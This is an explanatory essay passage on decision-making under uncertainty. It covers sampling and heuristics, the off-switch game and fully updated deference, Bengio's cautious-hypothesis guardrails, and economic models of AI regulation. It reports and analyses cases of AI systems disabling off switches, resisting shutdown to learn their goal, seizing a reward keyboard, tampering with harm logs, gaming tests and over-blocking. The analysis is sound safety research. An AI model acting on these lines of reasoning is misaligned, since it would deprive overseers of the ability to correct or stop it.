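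Deciding how long to think takes thought, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision. *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* (2021) avoids this regress by fixing the policy when designing the agent, so the agent doesn't have to optimise as it goes. In the paper's model, an agent choosing among options that initially look alike should pick a few and divide its time evenly among them.

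### Searching one model at a time

A reasoner can keep one model and look for a better one instead of averaging over all of them. *The Bounded Bayesian* (Laskey, 1992) analyses an agent that can consider only two models at once. At each step, the agent predicts from its current model, picks another to compare with it, and keeps whichever has the higher posterior probability. The comparison needs only the ratio of the two probabilities, so the agent never has to sum over all the models.

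Laskey proves that the agent's predictions approach those of the full average if one model on the list is true and the search keeps returning to every model. However, the agent must score each new model on all the data the agent has seen. If it compares models only on data from a fixed trial period, it will sometimes drop the true model by chance.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the correct model is compared with a fair-coin model. The fair-coin model wins 37% of trials with ten tosses, 18% with 100 tosses, and fewer than 0.1% with 1,000. But longer trials leave the agent using a bad model for longer, so Laskey suggests starting with short trials and gradually lengthening them. Someone who consults advisers can avoid this problem if each adviser keeps a record of their predictions.

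Laskey's guarantee applies only in the long run. Until then, the agent acts on one model, which is a problem when the best action under the more likely model is risky, as with the drug. Searching one model at a time therefore suits repeated predictions where feedback comes quickly and mistakes do little harm.

### Sampling a few hypotheses

Another approximation is to draw a few hypotheses at random according to their probabilities and take the action that does best on average across them. The reasoner doesn't need a complete list of hypotheses, because some sampling methods move from one to another using only local comparisons, as *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* explains.

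Vul and colleagues asked how many samples a reasoner should take when each sample takes time. Suppose you repeatedly choose between two options, one of which is right, and for each choice the probability that the first is right is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Acting takes ten seconds and each sample takes one second.

| Samples per decision | Right answers | Decisions per hour | Right answers per hour |
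| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 360 | 180 |
| 1 | 67% | 327 | 218 |
| 3 | 70% | 277 | 194 |
| 5 | 71% | 240 | 171 |

Even with unlimited samples, you would be right only 75% of the time. The first sample provides two-thirds of the possible improvement, and after that you do better by moving on to the next decision. If you lost as much from a wrong answer as you gained from a right one, taking one sample or three would be almost equally good.

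Some evidence suggests that people reason this way. When people learn to sort objects into two categories, the group's answers closely match the full Bayesian average, but each person's answers look as if they came from only one or a few rules. Vul and colleagues also estimated how many samples people used in 25 studies of repeated guessing, and found that people used more in studies where more money was at stake, with a correlation of 0.61. The studies differed in other ways too, so the stakes may not explain the whole correlation.

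The method works badly when a rare outcome matters a lot. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, where a player who imagines a single outcome will miss the one with the bullet five times out of six. In the drug example, one sample leads to full approval 90% of the time, for an average of −9.9. Ten samples miss the harmful hypothesis 35% of the time and average −1.9, which is still worse than refusing the drug without any thought.

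Vul and colleagues suggest sampling high-stakes possibilities more often than their probability warrants. Suppose the regulator draws the harmful hypothesis as often as the safe one, then corrects for this by giving each harmful draw a ninth of the weight of a safe one. Ten samples now average about 3.1, close to the 3.4 from the full calculation. (Two hypotheses don't require sampling, but the same method works with millions.) *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that people's tendency to think of extreme events too readily may be a rational use of limited time for this reason. People would still need to make the correction to avoid overestimating the danger.

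### Simple rules that ignore information

Simple rules save computation by ignoring most of the evidence. Suppose you want to predict which of two used cars will last longer, and the car with lower mileage lasts longer 80% of the time. To use mileage alone, you only need to learn whether lower or higher mileage predicts a longer life. One past comparison gets this right 80% of the time, and the majority of five gets it right 94% of the time. A method that weights ten features precisely has to estimate ten numbers, and with five examples those estimates would be mostly noise.

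In *Learning From Small Samples*, Simsek and Buckmann (2015) studied three kinds of rule: using one piece of information, considering several in order, and counting them all equally. They showed mathematically and on real data that a few examples are enough to make substantial progress in learning them.

A rule that counts features separately will fail when their combination matters, as it would if the drug were deadly only with a painkiller.

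Simple rules also do well when mistakes are easy to correct. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that software coordinating several AI models should track probabilities and ask for more information only when it is worth the resources needed to get it. But they accept that simple instructions work well for short or low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that such systems perform worse without explicit probabilities. They expect probabilities to help more in longer tasks, where uncertainty accumulates and the sources of evidence are no longer independent.

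### Does the Bayesian ideal guide limited minds?

The analyses of sampling and of computation both measure a limited reasoner against maximum expected utility. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questions the use of this standard in *Against strong bayesianism*. He accepts Bayesian statistics as a tool but rejects the view that an ideal Bayesian reasoner is a useful model for understanding less capable ones.

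Ngo's main argument compares the ideal Bayesian to Blockhead, an imaginary machine that looks up every response in a gigantic table. If the table contained the best action for every possible history of the next million years, Blockhead would behave perfectly throughout, but studying it would reveal nothing about how to think. Ngo argues that the ideal Bayesian is similar, because it simulates every possible universe instead of reasoning about one.

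Copying an ideal reasoner one feature at a time can also be a mistake. An ideal reasoner has no reason to revisit old evidence because it has already drawn every conclusion from it, but a person who never did so would miss a great deal. An ideal reasoner also gains nothing by making predictions before the data arrive, but people do, because predicting first stops them from inventing explanations afterwards.

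A commenter replies with the example of the Carnot engine, an idealised engine with the highest possible efficiency. Its equations alone will not improve a car's engine, but a good engine designer should know them. Another commenter points out that science relies on limits that no real system reaches, such as infinitely many particles in thermodynamics. Ngo answers that it is hard to say in general which idealisations are useful, and that we may overrate this one for intelligence because it is the one we can prove theorems about.

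Commenters reported different experiences with Bayesian reasoning in practice. One, who worked on a company's spelling and grammar checker, recognised that its tangled code was combining a prior with evidence. Two exponents that should have been equal were not, which led to the discovery that the team was testing the program partly on its training data. Another commenter, who spent ten years as a data journalist, found explicit Bayesian calculation very rarely useful.

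The Carnot reply convincingly defends the ideal as a standard for designers. Without the ideal, we couldn't tell that the regulator loses 5.3 on average by using ten samples, or that changing how it draws them recovers most of the loss. But Ngo is right that the ideal is a poor set of instructions, and even as a standard it needs changes. A conventional Bayesian is certain of all mathematical facts, so to represent someone who hasn't worked out whether a number is prime, Halpern and colleagues have to allow for "impossible" states in which a composite number is prime.

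### Combining worldviews without averaging their predictions

Ngo goes further in *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, arguing that we should reason with models that can be partly true rather than statements that must be true or false. In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022), Ngo considers how to act on several such models when you cannot merge them, perhaps because they are rival ideologies or scientific paradigms.

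One worldview might imply that you have a 90% chance of getting into MIT but would regret going, making a place worth −5 to you. Another might imply that you have a 1% chance but would love it, making a place worth +15. If you trust them equally and average the chances and the values separately, you get a 45.5% chance of something worth +5, so applying seems worth about +2.3. But applying is worth −4.5 under the first worldview and only +0.15 under the second.

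Averaging correctly avoids this mistake. Marginalising requires working out the value under each worldview before averaging, which gives about −2.2. Ngo acknowledges this but thinks people usually make the mistake, and adds that the correct method also has problems. Worldviews with different values may have no common scale of utility, and a worldview that implies enormous stakes can outweigh all the others.

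Ngo therefore proposes combining advice instead of predictions. You work out what each worldview recommends and which decisions matter most under it, then give it influence according to how useful its advice has been. In one version, worldviews have votes in an imagined parliament, and the chance of choosing a policy is proportional to its votes. Another version divides a budget between the worldviews. Half a budget usually achieves more than half as much as a full one, because the money goes to each worldview's top priorities first.

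Ngo considers several objections. Some choices allow no compromise, and there is less evidence about how good a worldview's advice is than about how accurate its predictions are. Bargaining well would also require the worldviews to understand each other, which is the work the proposal is meant to avoid. Ngo replies that real decisions usually offer many options, and that people find rough compromises natural even without a formal theory.

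The drug example shows that the proposal can do badly when utilities share a common scale. Suppose the "safe" hypothesis has 90% of the votes and the "harmful" one has 10%. If each votes for its favourite action, the regulator has a 90% chance of fully approving the drug, and the average utility is −9.9. Bargaining over this decision alone would not lead to limited approval, because if the drug is safe, this lottery is worth 9 and limited approval only 6. The proposal therefore makes most sense when you cannot compare utilities across worldviews, or when there are many decisions to trade.

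*The train to crazy town* similarly suggests that averaging over worldviews may suit ideal agents but is too risky for everyone else, who would do better to spread influence among the worldviews. But Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization*, which is about how to divide charitable spending, finds that the evidence for any one method of combining views is weak, even though the choice of method may matter more than the ethical theories themselves.

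### Conditions that favour each approach

Observing first makes sense when feedback is quick and easy to get, often without calculating what the observation is worth. If feedback is slow and delay does harm, a rough average over the hypotheses is better. For example, a doctor treating a patient in shock has to act on the likely causes before the laboratory results come back.

When many unknowns interact, the best question to settle first is one that makes others irrelevant. If the drug is a skin cream that may never reach the bloodstream, one good test could rule out all 20 interactions. If no observation simplifies the problem this much, sampling some of the possibilities is usually more practical than averaging over all of them.

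When mistakes are easy to reverse, a reasoner can act on a simple rule or a few samples and correct itself later. When they are not, it should spend more time thinking, especially about unlikely disasters, and look for evidence it can get without taking the risk.

Averaging also requires a prior good enough for the decision. If the regulator's experts disagree only within the range where limited approval is best, refining the prior will not change the decision, but the laboratory test could. The staff should therefore spend their time on the test. If the experts' estimates ranged from 5% to 40% and no test were available, the staff should work on the prior.

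## Should an AI system that is unsure of its goal act on the average or wait to learn more?

The regulator knew its goal and was unsure only about the drug. An AI system may also be unsure about its goal. Its designers want it to do what people want, but nobody can write that down completely, so each possible goal becomes another hypothesis. The system can average over these goals or find out more, for example by letting people correct it.

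Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a babysitting robot told to take the children to the park every Saturday. One Saturday the park is on fire and the mother is barricading the door, but the robot still tries to go. If it had instead been told to do whatever the mother wants, but not what that is, it could treat the barricade as evidence of what she wants and stay home.

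A robot with a fixed goal also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even without an instinct for self-preservation, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal would remove this incentive.

### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action. It can act immediately, disabling its off switch so that nobody can intervene, it can switch itself off, or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot is trying to maximise the human's utility, but only the human knows what the action is worth.

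Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10.

| Robot's choice | Action is good (0.6) | Action is bad (0.4) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act immediately | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is better than acting by 4. This difference is the value of information, because the human works like an error-free test. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the action might be good or might be bad. They compare this to the theorem that free evidence cannot lower expected utility.

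Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

The value of waiting falls to 2 when the human's error rate, e, is 40%, and above that the robot does better to disable the switch. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, acting would be worth 9 and waiting 9.5 − 10e, so it would wait only for a human who erred less than 5% of the time. If it were certain of its goal, it would not wait for anyone who might make a mistake. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, waiting is better only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot.

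Designers would sometimes want an AI system not to let its user switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

Waiting pays because the human's decision depends on what the action is worth. If lightning had a 50% chance of switching the robot off, waiting would be worth only 1. For a robot with normally distributed beliefs about the action's value, with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the general formula

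advantage of waiting = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here c is the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess, and r is the average rate at which the human's probability of approving an action rises with the action's value. The first term is what the robot gains because the overrides are not random, and the second is what it would lose if they were.

A robot that is less sure than the evidence warrants makes worse decisions, so the formula is not a reason to make the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from.

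Later work changes some of the game's assumptions. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates preferences and the robot estimates utilities from them. If the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even uncertainty may not be enough. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a version by Garber and colleagues in which the robot and the human have different information. Even a robot that shares the human's goals may then resist being switched off, for example because it has seen a test result that the human has not and expects the human to stop a good action.

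Another approach does without uncertainty about goals. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of fixed objectives can guarantee that an agent accepts correction in an adapted version of Garber's game. (AI safety researchers call such an agent "corrigible".)

### Why uncertainty alone does not produce caution

Suppose the robot cannot ask anyone, and nothing else will ever show whether the action is good. Acting is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0, so the robot acts, despite a 40% chance of doing harm. It behaves the same way as a robot that is certain the action is worth 2.

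Michael Cohen, who helped design the Mentee agent, makes this point in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*. However unsure an agent is of its goal, if it expects to learn nothing more, it will simply maximise the average of the candidate goals. Cohen argues that agents are cautious when they expect to learn, and measures this by the expected information gain:

G = E[ D(beliefs after m more steps ‖ beliefs now) ]

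D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which earlier measured how far the gambler's models were from the truth and here measures how far the agent expects its own beliefs to move. In the off-switch game, G is 0.67 for a human who never errs and zero for one who decides by tossing a coin.

A robot that expects to learn something may still have no reason to wait. If the human errs 45% of the time, G is about 0.005. But even if this human said "stop", the robot would still think the action 55% likely to be good, so it would act whatever the human said.

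Cohen also believes that an agent expects to learn only a finite amount about its goal over its lifetime. If so, the amount it still expects to learn must eventually shrink to almost nothing, and any caution that depends on it will fade too. Mentee hands control to its mentor less and less often for the same reason.

### The problem of fully updated deference

The robot may also be able to learn even if it disables its off switch. Suppose the human errs 10% of the time, so waiting is worth 5. If the robot could disable the switch, study the human's past choices and then decide with only a 5% chance of error, it would get 5.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both how well the agent judges its own uncertainty and where else it can get information.

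Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call the general problem "fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with an AI that has three equally likely theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI concludes that people don't want blue paperclips, which leaves two theories.

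1. If it makes only red paperclips, only yellow staples, or half of each, it expects to achieve half of what is possible.
2. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they really want. The AI prefers this if it expects the result to score above half by the correct theory. With a thousand theories left, a guess would be right only 0.1% of the time, so being switched off would look better still.
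3. But if it resists, finds out which theory is correct and then acts on it, it expects to achieve everything.

The third option is the best by the AI's own standards, and once the AI has finished learning, it has no reason to defer. It can foresee this from the start, so it has a reason to protect itself even while it is still very unsure. The people in the example want neither paperclips nor staples, so the AI ends up pursuing the wrong goal and they cannot stop it.

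Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper, replied that the example assumes an absurd prior, which gives zero probability to every goal except three kinds of office supplies. He added that resisting in order to observe is a problem only if observing could do harm, and that an AI would ask permission first if it thought harm was possible. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking, even if it is still uncertain, once it expects to lose more by looking for evidence than it would gain. Cohen identified the same condition.

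Russell also argued that the list of goals doesn't have to be perfect. If it contains a goal that would give people 99.9% of what they could get from the true one, an AI that maximised it would probably still do far more for them than they could do for themselves. This is correct if a nearly correct goal leads to a nearly ideal outcome. In the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explains why it may not. An estimated goal can match the true one almost everywhere, but a powerful optimiser will search for the places where the estimate is highest, and those may be where it is most wrong. This is the optimizer's curse applied to goals instead of options.

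### Aligned but not correctable

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, does not find fully updated deference very worrying in itself. In a comment on Cohen's post, Shah argues that maximising the average would be fine if the AI's list of goals included the true one and the AI interpreted its evidence correctly. The AI would then be aligned with what people want, although it would prevent them from correcting it or switching it off.

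Defenders of goal uncertainty argue similarly that the AI resists being switched off because it expects to do better than people would, whichever goal on its list is correct. If the true goal is on the list and the AI's beliefs are accurate, it is right about this, and switching it off would be a mistake. If it is wrong, either the list omits the true goal or its beliefs are inaccurate. On this view, the problem of fully updated deference is the same as the problem of misspecification, together with a risk that competition will favour AI systems that act effectively over those that form accurate beliefs.

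The defence correctly locates the fault, but people want an off switch mainly because they doubt that they can get the list right. Yudkowsky agrees that a perfect rule for learning what people want would produce a good outcome, but he objects that the AI would not let its designers fix a mistake in the rule. Uncertainty about goals can therefore make an AI safer while it still has a lot to learn from people, but it can't protect people from an error that learning can't correct.

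Shah thinks it is hard to draw up a list of goals guaranteed to include the true one, and just as hard to make an AI interpret its evidence correctly. Applying Bayes' rule requires the probability of each observation under each goal, and Shah points out that no fact about the world fixes these probabilities. For instance, if a writer rewrites an article several times and curses at the keyboard, the designers must decide what that shows about the writer's goals.

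A refusal can be equally hard to interpret. In the example Zhu and colleagues give of their model of an editing assistant, a user has less than a 2% chance of accepting an edit that would improve the work by 4 units, because having to check it counts as 8 units against accepting it. An assistant that ignored the burden of checking would conclude that the user disliked the edit.

Bengio's example is an AI that people reward by pressing a key. If the AI takes the key press itself as its goal, it has a reason to seize the keyboard. An audience member objected that an AI would not do this if it treated key presses as evidence of what people want, because seizing the keyboard would destroy its only source of evidence. But while people control the keyboard, both interpretations of the key presses fit everything the AI has seen.

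Cohen is less pessimistic than Shah about interpreting evidence, but adds that the AI must understand the true goal well by the time it stops learning. Shah replies that its understanding need not be perfect. For example, a household robot can be useful without working out the ideal cleaning schedule.

All this assumes an AI that keeps explicit probabilities for different goals, which the usual methods of training neural networks do not produce. Yudkowsky considers this a basic obstacle, while Russell thinks future systems might combine neural networks with parts that designers can program directly. Training could also encourage deference without these probabilities. *The Veto Variable* describes the researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that rewarding an AI for deferring, and penalising it for avoiding shutdown, could make it reliably correctable.

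### Acting on the most cautious plausible hypothesis

Averaging can also go wrong when the AI knows which outcomes are harmful but not which actions cause them. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members have different theories of the world, all equally consistent with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of the probability of harm gives each member equal weight, so the others can pull the average below the correct member's estimate. The highest estimate, however, can't be lower than the correct member's.

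Bengio's talk gives a simpler example, in which a robot must choose between two doors. Under one theory, people die if it goes left and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the other, it gets cake if it goes left and nothing happens if it goes right. A robot that picks one theory at random and trusts it has a 25% chance of killing people. Going right is safe under both theories. But averaging would also favour going right if deaths counted as much worse than missing out on cake. The example is therefore an argument against trusting a single theory, and the committee is the better argument against averaging.

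Some hypotheses are much less plausible than others, so Bengio and colleagues take the highest estimate only among the plausible ones. They rank the hypotheses by posterior probability and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for it and all those ranked above it. Suppose α is 3% and there are four hypotheses about a proposed action.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Fraction of total so far | Probability of harm | Kept? |
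| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 100% | 0.1% | Yes |
| B | 25% | 26% | 1% | Yes |
| C | 4% | 4% | 60% | Yes |
| D | 1% | 1% | 90% | No |

The average probability of harm is 3.6%, so a guardrail that averages and blocks anything above 5% would allow the action. The cautious guardrail uses the 60% from hypothesis C and blocks it. The bound is

P(harm | true hypothesis) ≤ max P(harm | h), over the hypotheses h that are kept

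It holds at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis.

1. The true hypothesis generated the data, so its posterior rarely falls far. The chance that it ever drops below δ times its prior is at most δ.
2. If it never drops that far, its posterior stays above α. The combined probability of any group of hypotheses is at most 1, so the true hypothesis always passes the test.
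3. The highest estimate among the hypotheses that pass is therefore at least as high as the true one.

If each of the four hypotheses has a prior of 25%, an α of 3% gives a guarantee of about 88%. If the true hypothesis has a prior of one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires an α below one in 100,000, so the guardrail would have to include some extremely unlikely hypotheses.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. After enough data, the guardrail can use the single hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm, and the true probability of harm will be no higher than that hypothesis predicts. They consider the assumption of independent data unrealistic, and nobody knows in advance how much data would be enough.

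Both results require the true hypothesis to be on the list. They also assume that someone has specified what counts as harm and that the system can calculate the posteriors accurately. If the system estimates the posteriors with a neural network, the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit the network's errors.

The guardrail must also allow for its records of harm being wrong. The hypotheses "this causes harm" and "this causes the log to show harm" make the same predictions as long as the log works, so evidence can't distinguish them. But if α is small enough, the guardrail will very probably keep both. It could then block the first attempt to tamper with the log, if tampering counts as harm under the first hypothesis.

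### Does the cautious rule work better than averaging?

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated game with ten options, in which an agent learned from experience which ones gave the most reward. If a reward exceeded a certain limit, the game exploded and ended, so pursuing reward conflicted with staying safe. Each game lasted up to 25 turns, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

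With α close to zero, the cautious guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The averaging guardrail also prevented every death when it blocked actions at a low enough probability of harm. A tolerance of 10% is too high for repeated decisions, because taking that risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of dying.

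The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious rule to averaging with a stricter threshold. In the example with four hypotheses, lowering the threshold from 5% to 3% would also block the action. The main advantage of the cautious rule is its guarantee about the true probability of harm. Averaging gives a weaker guarantee, that this probability is at most the average divided by the posterior of the true hypothesis. If C were true, that bound would be 3.6% / 4%, or about 90%, compared with 60% from the cautious rule.

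The cautious rule can also permanently block a harmless action. Bengio and colleagues note that some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still predict harm where there is none. The agent can't refute these hypotheses if the guardrail never lets it try the action, just as AIXI with a dogmatic prior never learns that deviating from its policy is safe. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, but leave the problem open.

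### When doing nothing is also harmful

A guardrail that blocks every risky action treats inaction as safe. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of dying without treatment, and the most cautious plausible hypothesis gives a 20% chance of dying with it. A guardrail with a 5% limit would block the treatment, even though treatment lowers the risk of death even under that hypothesis. Refusal matters less if the AI only proposes ideas for research. But if the AI refuses too often, its operators may be tempted to raise the limit until the AI is useful.

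*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guard program can block every forbidden output of a language model and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. If no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. A guardrail can therefore create risks through what it blocks, though the theorem does not show how often this would matter in practice.

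In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed building guardrails from a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts the world but has no goals. It would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal organisation that is developing the idea, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

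The version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the odds of harm from an action with the odds of harm from abstaining. It would allow the treatment, because the odds of death are 1 to 4 with it and 1 to 1 without it. But the comparison depends on the estimate for abstaining, so an AI that overestimated the danger of doing nothing would approve risks that it should block.

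This guardrail relies on the posterior probability of harm, which is an average over hypotheses, rather than on the highest plausible estimate. The new theorem also answers a different question, whether training might accidentally produce a predictor that hides danger. It states that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error, before any training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this fraction. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

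Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a predictor could cause the harms they consider only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They argue that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. They do not measure either number. The paper does not cover deliberate misuse, errors caused by limited data or computing power, or the safety of larger agents built around the predictor.

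The 2024 bound was on the probability of harm under the true hypothesis. The 2026 theorem measures harm by the posterior, and does not establish whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers. If the data contained no evidence that the drug was deadly when taken with a common painkiller, a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly could still let an AI recommend the two together.

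## Should governments restrict AI before there is evidence of harm, or learn from its use first?

Governments deciding what to do about AI are in much the same position as the drug regulator, except that the product changes every few months. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI systems improve quickly, but their effects on society take time to discover. Governments may entrench ineffective or harmful rules if they act early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

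The evidence is also stronger for some harms than for others. There is now solid evidence that criminals use AI for fraud and cyberattacks, but concern about loss of control still rests on laboratory studies, models and theory. Some companies have already acted without evidence of harm. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

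Waiting is useful only if evidence arrives in the meantime. Two economic models of AI adoption lead to different conclusions largely because they assume different sources for that evidence.

### If evidence arrives with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which it does damage in every sector that uses it, and some sectors cannot switch back. If a disaster is coming, it has a constant chance λ of arriving each year. Each quiet year therefore makes a disaster look less likely:

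dp/dt = −λ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that a disaster is coming. A sector should switch when

gain from switching now > p × λ × η × loss

where η is the chance that the sector will be unable to switch back, and the loss covers all the later years in which it is stuck. The least dangerous sectors switch first. In the paper's numerical example, p starts at 20%, λ is 5% a year and η is one half. The formula then gives these shares of sectors using the new technology:

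| Year | Probability of disaster | New technology grows 0.6 points faster than the old | New technology grows 1.8 points faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. After the first few decades, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly than one that improves slowly. This is partly because the damage it could do grows with its abilities, and partly because a short delay loses little of the benefits' total value when most of them lie far in the future.

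These dates are not a forecast. The example assumes the two technologies are equally good at first, so nobody gains by switching in year 0 even if the new one is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman also say the parameters' true values are hugely uncertain.

The case for delay depends on the assumption that the disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, so society learns as much by waiting as by adopting it. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption mostly for simplicity, and they accept that early adoption may in practice speed up learning or increase the risk.

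### If evidence comes from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. There are two periods. In each, full adoption of AI brings a benefit b, and also does damage d if the AI is harmful, with d larger than b. If a fraction x of the economy adopts harmful AI in the first period, the harm comes to light with probability x. If nothing comes to light, the probability of harm falls from p to

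p(1 − x) / (p(1 − x) + 1 − p)

When x is zero, this is still p, so a government that keeps AI out of use learns nothing by waiting.

Suppose first that adoption is reversible. Full adoption reveals the truth, and the AI stays in use for the second period only if it is safe. The total value is b − pd + γ(1 − p)b, where γ is the discount factor. This is positive if

p < (1 + γ)b / (d + γb)

With b = 1, d = 3 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 49%. For a single decision it would be b/d, or 33%.

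If adoption is irreversible, the government can expand it later but never reduce it. For probabilities near b/d, the best first-period level is then a compromise:

x = 1/2 + (b − pd) / (2γp(d − b))

(Gans's January 2024 manuscript prints both results slightly differently, but these follow from its payoffs.)

Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning", because evidence arrives without anyone adopting the AI. The next table compares first-period adoption under the two assumptions for a lab that would detect harmful AI half the time.

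| | No learning | Lab learning | Learning from use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible, 30% chance of harm | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversible, 35% chance of harm | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Irreversible, 30% chance of harm | 100% | 0% | 59% |
| Irreversible, 35% chance of harm | 0% | 0% | 46% |

The benefits and damages are the same throughout, so the differences within each row come only from how the government learns. Evidence from a lab never speeds up adoption, and it can justify waiting if adoption is irreversible. Evidence from use can lead a pessimistic government to try AI, and it makes an optimistic one more careful if adoption is irreversible. Over two periods, the drug regulator likewise started early when only use would reveal the harm and waited when the evidence would come from another country.

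Gans's model supports large-scale adoption partly because the chance of finding a harm rises in proportion to use. If 1% of users were enough to reveal a harm, a government could learn almost everything from a small trial.

### Which assumption fits AI?

Gans expects lab evidence to work well where a product behaves the same way in the lab as outside, as many drugs and building materials do. It works less well where the harm depends on how people respond. For example, AI that makes students' work hard to assess might discourage them from studying, but over several years it might also give them better teaching. A short trial could miss the improvement in teaching.

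Tests of AI models have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and find loopholes in the tests. This makes evidence from use more important, but use can be hard to reverse. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

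So no single row of the table applies to all AI systems. A customer-service chatbot is easy to withdraw, and its mistakes soon show up in complaints. Publishing the weights of a model that can help design a virus cannot be undone, and the first clear evidence of harm might be an outbreak.

### Releasing AI to a few people first

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) consider a limited release before a general one. In their model, the chance of learning something rises quickly with the first users and more slowly after that. Suppose a test on a million people would certainly reveal how harmful a product is, a test on 250,000 would have a 50% chance of doing so, and the information is worth 1,000,000. If each user adds an expected net harm of 1, the smaller test is better, because it is worth 500,000 − 250,000 = 250,000 and the larger one is worth 1,000,000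 − 1,000,000 = 0.

A developer who thinks the harm is only half as large would prefer to test on all million people. Developers may also ignore harm that falls on others. The usual economic remedy for that is a tax equal to the harm, but it works badly when the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk:

- If the developer pays after harm occurs, an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too widely.
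- If the developer pays in advance, the right tax depends on what the developer believes. The regulator can't observe this, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

A cap on the number of test users avoids both problems. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each tests on as many people as the cap allows. The regulator then uses the results to approve the product or withdraw it. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example, though Anthropic restricted it voluntarily.

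The model measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so the cap is right only if those beliefs are accurate. It also assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users, which would not be true of an AI system that could copy itself out of the test.

Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that if release is irreversible, the regulator should simply allow or forbid it. But they treat the second period as irrelevant in that case. In Gans's model, the government can still decide whether to expand a limited release, so starting with one can be worthwhile even when nobody can undo it.

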